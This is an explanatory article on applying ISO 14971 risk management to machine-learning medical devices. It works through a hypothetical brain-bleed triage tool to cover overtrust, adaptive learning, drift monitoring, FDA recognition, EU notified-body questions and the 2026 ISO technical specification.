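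The manufacturer can also try to reduce overtrust by design. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36% of cases, and in 18% when the software also displayed a heatmap of the image areas on which it based its advice. That is a large improvement, but it does not eliminate overtrust. A protective measure might be a timer that moves any unread scan to the front of the queue after two hours. Training and warnings come last in ISO 14971's order of priority for risk controls.

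### Devices that keep learning

ISO's final draft describes two ways in which a model can change after the manufacturer has tested it and released it to hospitals. In planned retraining, the manufacturer collects patient data, retrains the model and releases a new version. In continuous learning, the model's parameters change with each new patient. According to Greenlight Guru's summary, the guide recommends that adaptive devices have limits on how far performance can change, continuous validation, and the option of returning to an earlier validated model.

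If the triage device learns from radiologists' reports, the **limits** might allow it to adjust its alert threshold within a set range but not to start flagging tumours, which would change its intended use. For **continuous validation**, the device could test each candidate update on a fixed set of scans that it never trains on, and reject any update that scores below a set minimum on scans from any type of scanner. The fixed set becomes less reliable over thousands of updates because some will pass by luck, so the manufacturer has to add fresh scans. **Returning to an earlier model** requires a copy of that model, a rule for when to restore it, and a record of which version read which scan, so that somebody can recheck the affected patients.

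Reverting to the old model will restore performance if a bad update caused the drop. It may not help if the cause was a new scanner at the hospital, because the old model wasn't trained on images from that scanner either. In that case, the safer fallback is to read scans in order of arrival.

Overtrust makes continued learning more dangerous. If a radiologist skims a scan because the device didn't flag it, misses a bleed and reports the scan as normal, the device learns from that report that similar scans are normal. It is then more likely to miss a similar bleed. A manufacturer can break this feedback loop by having a second radiologist read a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the device's output.

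Devices that keep learning after release also pose a regulatory problem, because an authorisation normally covers the device as the regulator reviewed it. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, submitted with the application to sell the device, lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. The plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and assesses its benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes by those methods without applying again.

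The maker of the triage device could use a plan to retrain the model every six months on new scans from the rare machine, provided sensitivity improves on those scans and does not fall elsewhere, but it could not use the same plan to extend the device to children. Such plans work well for changes the manufacturer can foresee, so they suit planned retraining better than a model that changes with every patient.

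### From choosing controls to release

Clause 7 of the guide covers risk control. With ML, a control that reduces one risk can easily increase another. Lowering the triage device's alert threshold catches more bleeds, but the extra false alarms may lead radiologists to ignore the alerts. The manufacturer therefore has to measure missed bleeds, false alarms and the radiologists' behaviour again after every such change.

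Under clause 8, the manufacturer judges all the remaining risks together. These risks can depend on each other, so it can't just add them up. On a busy night there are more scans, longer queues and less careful readers, so a miss is more likely to go unnoticed just when the delay is longest. ISO's final draft has a separate subclause on disclosing significant residual risks. For the triage device, that would mean telling hospitals that sensitivity is 95% on common machines and 70% on the rare one, because an overall figure of 90% would mislead a hospital that owns the rare one.

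In the review under clause 9, the last check before sale, the manufacturer also confirms that it has a way to collect information once the device is in use. For an ML device, this takes preparation. For example, a manufacturer that hasn't arranged with hospitals to see radiologists' final reports will have no way to learn about missed bleeds.

### Monitoring after release

Clause 10 is short but covers the longest part of a device's life. Even a locked model can get worse through drift, a change in the data it receives or in what those data mean. For example, a software update that sharpens a scanner's images changes the data. If doctors start treating tiny bleeds they used to ignore, the meaning changes, because a scan that shows one no longer counts as normal. In AAMI's 2023 press release, Baird told manufacturers to expect changes they cannot control in their data, cloud services and AI,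 and to have the means to respond in place beforehand.

FDA's draft guidance is more specific about what to monitor, including changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence and users' behaviour, shifts in the input data, and corrupted data such as missing values or duplicate records. The manufacturer should also plan how to release corrections and how to tell users what it finds. The agency notes that users may not notice a decline in performance, particularly if the device is part of a highly automated process or makes predictions that a different clinician will follow up.

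The rare machine scans 2,000 patients a year, of whom about 40 have a bleed, or roughly three a month. With so few cases, even a severe drop in the device's sensitivity on that machine, such as from 70% to 50%, would be hard to detect.

| Time since the fall | Bleeds scanned | Expected misses at 70% | Expected misses at 50% | Chance of at least the higher number with no fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
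| 3 months | 10 | 3 | 5 | 15% |
| 6 months | 20 | 6 | 10 | 5% |
| 12 months | 40 | 12 | 20 | Under 1% |

Five misses in the first three months would not be alarming, since an unchanged device would miss at least that many in about one three-month period out of seven. It takes six months to a year to be reasonably sure that sensitivity has fallen, and a smaller fall would take longer to detect. The overall figures are little help, because sensitivity across all machines falls only from 90% to 86%.

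The table also assumes that somebody eventually finds every missed bleed. Suppose sensitivity is still 70%, so the device catches 28 of the 40 bleeds, but overtrusting radiologists find only half of the other 12. The hospital's records will then show 34 bleeds, of which the device caught 28, so overtrust will make the device's sensitivity appear to be 82%.

Manufacturers can get earlier warnings from data that don't depend on a diagnosis. The rare machine produces more than 160 scans a month, enough to notice quickly that the images have become brighter or that the device is flagging half as many scans as before. These changes don't show whether patients are being harmed, and the FDA acknowledges that drift is not always a safety concern, but manufacturers can use them to decide when to have experts read a sample of scans. Manufacturers have to decide how large a shift should trigger this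 review, because even the new ISO specification names drift thresholds without developing them, as NSF points out.

In the United States, manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the usual route to market for AI devices. The agency can require monitoring for new device types and for the highest-risk devices.

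There is little evidence on how AI devices perform after release. Censinet, which sells risk management software to healthcare organisations, reports that about 6.3% of AI devices have been recalled and attributes the recalls to problems specific to AI algorithms. The figure is second-hand, and the attribution may be wrong because AI devices can also have ordinary software faults. A recall rate also excludes problems that nobody noticed. Censinet cites a 2025 study of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices, fewer than half of which came with key validation details such as sample size or patient demographics. Without those details, a hospital can't tell whether its patients resemble those in the manufacturer's tests, and it has little to compare its results with if it suspects that a device is getting worse.

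## Using the guide with regulators and notified bodies, and the ISO specification of 2026

Once the maker of the triage device has finished its risk management, it still has to satisfy the FDA in the United States and a notified body in the European Union. A notified body is an organisation designated under EU law to assess whether a medical device may go on sale. The FDA and the notified bodies both know ISO 14971 well, but the guide has a different standing with each.

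### Recognition by the FDA

Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to recognise standards that manufacturers can use to meet part of its requirements. For example, a company that tests its syringes by a recognised method can send the agency a declaration of conformity. Matt Williams, vice president of standards at AAMI (2023), pointed out that this may reduce the test documentation the company has to submit. Recognition does not oblige anyone to use the standard.

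A declaration saves less work for a guide to risk management, which contains no test to pass. If the maker of the triage device declares that it followed the guide, the FDA still has to read the risk management file to learn whether the maker noticed the problem with the rare machine. The maker mainly gains some confidence that the reviewer accepts the guide's account of ML hazards.

The FDA recognised the consensus report of 2022, not the guide. TechNation dated the decision to the turn of 2023 and quoted Lewelling, who called the report the first AI-focused document that the FDA had recognised. The agency can add a document to its database before it publishes the formal notice, which in this case appeared on 2 August in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official gazette. The guide had by then been on sale for more than four months, but the notice names only AAMI CR34971:2022.

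The FDA still appears to recognise the 2022 consensus report, as its later notices have not replaced it with the guide or the ISO specification. In the Federal Register (2025) of 26 June, the FDA replaced an older AAMI technical information report, on software development, with its 2023 edition. It therefore does recognise and update such reports, but it left the entry for the consensus report unchanged. FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026), from February, adds another AAMI consensus report, on the cybersecurity of ML devices, but nothing on ISO 14971 and AI. The FDA notice of August 2026, two months after ISO published its specification, includes neither the specification nor the guide. The FDA's searchable database can be more current than the notices, so it is the place to confirm this.

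The lag matters less because the report and the guide have the same technical content. A manufacturer that worked from the guide can cite the recognised report in its submission if it also names the edition it used.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives the consensus report a more definite role. In it, the FDA asks for a risk management file with every AI device and recommends that manufacturers develop the file using the recognised version of ISO 14971. Because AI devices can carry new or different risks, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers "incorporate the considerations" in the consensus report. The guide had been out for almost two years by then, but the FDA referred to the consensus report, which it had recognised.

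The FDA then singles out the risk that users lack information or misunderstand it. A hospital with the rare machine could do either if it saw only the triage device's overall sensitivity. The agency also wants the assessment to cover all stages of use, including installation and maintenance. For example, a technician might install the device at that hospital without turning on the setting that rejects scans from the rare machine, and the radiologists would have no reason to suspect that it was off.

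The FDA marked this text as a draft, not for implementation. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, who may take another approach that satisfies the law. Anyone preparing a submission should look for a final version and check which edition it cites.

### What European notified bodies ask

In August 2022 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group called on notified bodies to develop common guidance for manufacturers. One result is *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, a 28-page questionnaire from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, and IG-NB, its German counterpart. IG-NB had published its own versions since 2020, and the two associations adopted the joint version on 14 November 2024. They present the questions as best practice but do not claim that the list is complete or mandatory.

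Most of the questions on risk cite clauses of ISO 14971. Here are five of them in shortened form, with what each might bring up for the triage device:

| Has the manufacturer assessed ... | Clauses cited | Triage device |
|---|---|---|
| the risk from imbalanced datasets? | 5.3, 5.4, 5.5 | Few training scans come from the rare machine |
| the risk of use in a different patient population? | 5.4, 5.5 | A hospital runs children's scans through it |
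| the risk from inputs in the wrong format? | 5.2 | A scanner update changes the image resolution |
| the residual risks, and whether they are acceptable? | 6, 7, 8 | Sensitivity on the rare machine stays below 85% |
| the risks of taking the device out of service? | 5.4 | Radiologists go on assuming that urgent scans come first |

The reference list places BS/AAMI 34971:2023 among the main standards, immediately after ISO 14971. The guide uses the same clause numbers as ISO 14971, so a manufacturer asked about clause 5.3 can turn to the same clause in the guide.

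Some of the questions are easy to match to a clause but harder to answer. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the clinical benefit outweighs the additional risks of AI when compared with conventional methods for the same use. For the triage device, the conventional method is to read scans in order of arrival, so its maker needs to know how long patients with bleeds wait under both systems, as well as the device's sensitivity. The associations also ask whether the manufacturer has tested for overtrust, that is, whether users "blindly trust the product or check the results".

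Learning in the field changes a device's performance, and a large enough change may require a new conformity assessment before the changed device goes on the market. Manufacturers have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that learn this way. Notified bodies therefore don't consider these devices certifiable unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely within the scope of the validation in their technical documentation.

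Under that exception, a notified body could accept a triage device that moves its alert threshold only within a range the manufacturer has already tested, though the associations stress that each certification is a case-by-case decision. The manufacturer could offer the kind of controls that the guide recommends for adaptive devices. A device that can learn any threshold would have little chance of being accepted. In the United States, by contrast, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan.

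The questionnaire does not address the specific requirements of the EU's AI Act. Team-NB and IG-NB left those for a comprehensive revision, so manufacturers should check whether a later version has replaced version 1.

*AI and Medical Devices* (Mannion, 2025), an article for the British consultancy 8fold Governance, says that regulators in Britain and the EU had not formally adopted the guide. The MHRA supported the first white paper, and BSI runs a notified body as well as publishing standards, but neither connection is evidence that device reviewers there use the guide.

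### How many manufacturers use it

FDA recognition permits manufacturers to cite the consensus report, and the questionnaire refers them to the guide, but neither proves that they follow it. The FDA's notices and the questionnaire don't include a count of users, and a reliable count would be hard to make because most of the evidence is in risk management files that companies do not publish. A public device summary that cited the guide would show that the manufacturer had consulted it, but not whether the manufacturer had changed anything as a result.

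Indirect evidence suggests some demand for the guide. NSF describes it as the closest thing the field had to consensus guidance for three years, and firms such as Greenlight Guru and 8fold Governance have explained it to potential customers. But these firms have something to sell, and an article about the guide can attract readers who never apply it. The clearest example of a user is a regulator, Saudi Arabia's SFDA. Manufacturers who follow the SFDA's risk management chapter are using some of the consensus report's advice, perhaps without having heard of AAMI.

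### From the guide to an ISO specification

Choe told TechNation that AAMI's consensus report would become a technical information report and then, possibly, a proposal for an international document. The ISO committee for quality management of medical devices took up the subject with committees from the International Electrotechnical Commission and the European standards body CEN. ISO released a first draft on 14 August 2025 for a ballot that ran until November. A second ballot, on a revised draft, ran from 26 February to 21 May 2026, and ISO published the document in June as ISO/TS 24971-2:2026. TS stands for technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

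In the final draft of the specification, ISO credits the guide only with "valuable input", which is closer to the truth than Mannion's description of the specification as an "internationally-recognised copy" of the guide. The two documents have the same purpose, and both follow the clauses of ISO 14971 in order without adding requirements to it. But ISO's committee rearranged and rewrote a good deal, as the contents pages, NSF's review and the different meanings of autonomy in the two introductions show.

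| Subject | The guide (2023) | The ISO specification (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics related to safety | About six pages in clause 5.3 | About nine pages in Annex C, with a catalogue of questions |
| Bias | Part of clause 5.3 | An annex of its own, about three pages |
| Chains from hazard to harm | A shorter table in Annex B | A table of 15 rows in Annex B |
| Autonomy | A possible adaptation of IMDRF's categories | A scale of six levels |
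| After release | At most a page | Two to three pages, with retraining and continuous learning kept apart |
| Scope | Machine learning | Machine learning, except large language models and generative AI |

Mannion's article was originally about the guide, and Mannion renamed it after ISO published the specification, which explains the description. Mannion also treats FDA recognition of the consensus report as recognition of the ISO specification. This mistake is riskier because the FDA recognises particular documents, so a manufacturer that relied on the article could declare conformity to a document the FDA has not recognised.

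The new autonomy scale runs from level 0, manual support, to level 5, which NSF describes as full autonomy with continuous learning. The specification also uses a method for breaking a task into functions, taken from an older technical report on electrical medical equipment. A manufacturer can then ask whether the software or a person generates the options, which of them chooses one and which carries it out. With the ordinary triage device, the software arranges the queue and the radiologist makes the diagnosis, but the version that signs off unflagged scans also makes the diagnosis for most patients.

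The scale has a drawback, at least as NSF describes it, because its top level combines two separate sources of risk, acting alone and learning in use. A locked version that signs off scans would presumably rank below level 5 because it doesn't learn, even though nobody checks its work. The lower level is therefore not good evidence that the device is low-risk.

The specification covers three ways of changing a device after release: planned retraining, continuous learning and concept improvement. If the triage device kept missing bleeds in scans from the rare machine even after retraining, its maker could go back to the concept (in ISO's terms, the choice of model, learning algorithm and acceptance criteria) and perhaps build a separate model for that machine. Each kind of change needs different precautions. A manufacturer can test a retrained model before any hospital receives it, but a model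 that learns continuously needs safeguards that work while patients are being scanned.

### What NSF liked and what it found missing

NSF, an organisation that tests products and advises manufacturers, published a review of the specification on 8 July 2026. NSF praised how the specification fits into ISO 14971, which lets companies adopt it without restructuring their quality systems. It judged the hazard table the most useful part and suggested that manufacturers use it as a benchmark for their own analyses. NSF also found that the specification deals seriously with autonomy and with the period after release, where ML devices are hardest to manage.

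That period brings the most new work. According to NSF, where monitoring is relevant to safety, the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier model and how often to check for drift. It should also cover version control for the device, the model, the training data and the test data. NSF advises manufacturers whose plans omit these points to add them first.

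NSF objects most sharply to the exclusion of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and generative AI. It argues that these are also ML models trained by ML algorithms on data, so on a strict reading the specification contradicts itself. That argument goes too far, because a document can define a broad class and then exclude part of it. But the practical complaint is sound, because the draft excludes any ML device "employing" these technologies, and many devices combine them with ordinary ML.

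Suppose the triage device gets a generative component that removes noise from scans before the main model reads them. Taken literally, the exclusion would then cover the whole product, including the classifier, for which the specification is suitable. The new component also adds a hazard, because it could smooth away a faint bleed. ISO 14971 still applies to the whole product, so the manufacturer would have to meet its requirements without the specification's advice. NSF expects manufacturers of such hybrids to decide which parts the specification covers and justify the decision in their risk files. Here, it would be sensible to apply the specification to the classifier and separately analyze what the noise remover can erase or invent.

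NSF attributes the difficulty to the specification's assumption that an ML model has a limited range of outputs and a definable right answer. A scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't, so the manufacturer can count misses, but a drafted report can be wrong in many more ways. NSF believes most devices now on the market fit the assumption.

Its other main objection is that the specification identifies concerns but seldom explains how to measure them. These include sample sizes, drift thresholds, the reliability of labels and the risks of selecting features (the properties of the data that a model uses). No single number could suit both a brain scanner and a skin app, and the paper acknowledges that leaving these matters to the manufacturer is arguably appropriate for a technical specification.

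This defence works better for thresholds than for methods. A specification can show how to calculate a sample size without dictating the answer. For example, the triage device needs a sensitivity of 85% on the rare machine to meet its maker's limit. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the maker needs this many bleeds:

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

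Only 2% of patients have a bleed, so a test on consecutive patients would need about 9,800 of them, which would take nearly five years on a machine that scans 2,000 a year. The manufacturer would instead have to collect scans of known bleeds from other hospitals with the same machine. A short worked example like this would help many manufacturers see the problem before they run the test.

### Which document to use now

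The guide still seems to be current. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) shop marked AAMI's edition "Most recent" in June 2026, and there is no sign that AAMI or BSI has withdrawn the guide since ISO published the specification. The status of AAMI's consensus report is less certain, because the ANSI shop lists it as "Historical" while BSI's shop lists it as "Current". These are the sellers' labels, and they don't change what the FDA has recognised.

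A manufacturer should use the ISO specification for any new device within the specification's scope. It is newer than the 2023 guide, covers hazards more fully and gives much more detail on what happens after release. Companies in any country can also use it without explaining why they chose an American or British document. For a US submission, the manufacturer should also show how its file covers the considerations in the consensus report, as long as that is the version the FDA recognises.

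A company whose existing file follows the guide does not need to start again. It can compare its hazards with the 15 rows of the new table and then check its plans for retraining, rollback and drift. The specification does not cover devices built on large language models. The maker of such a device can still use the guide's questions about data, bias and overtrust to look for hazards, but AAMI and BSI finished the guide before these models were common in medicine, so the maker will have to identify hazards such as invented findings without its help.
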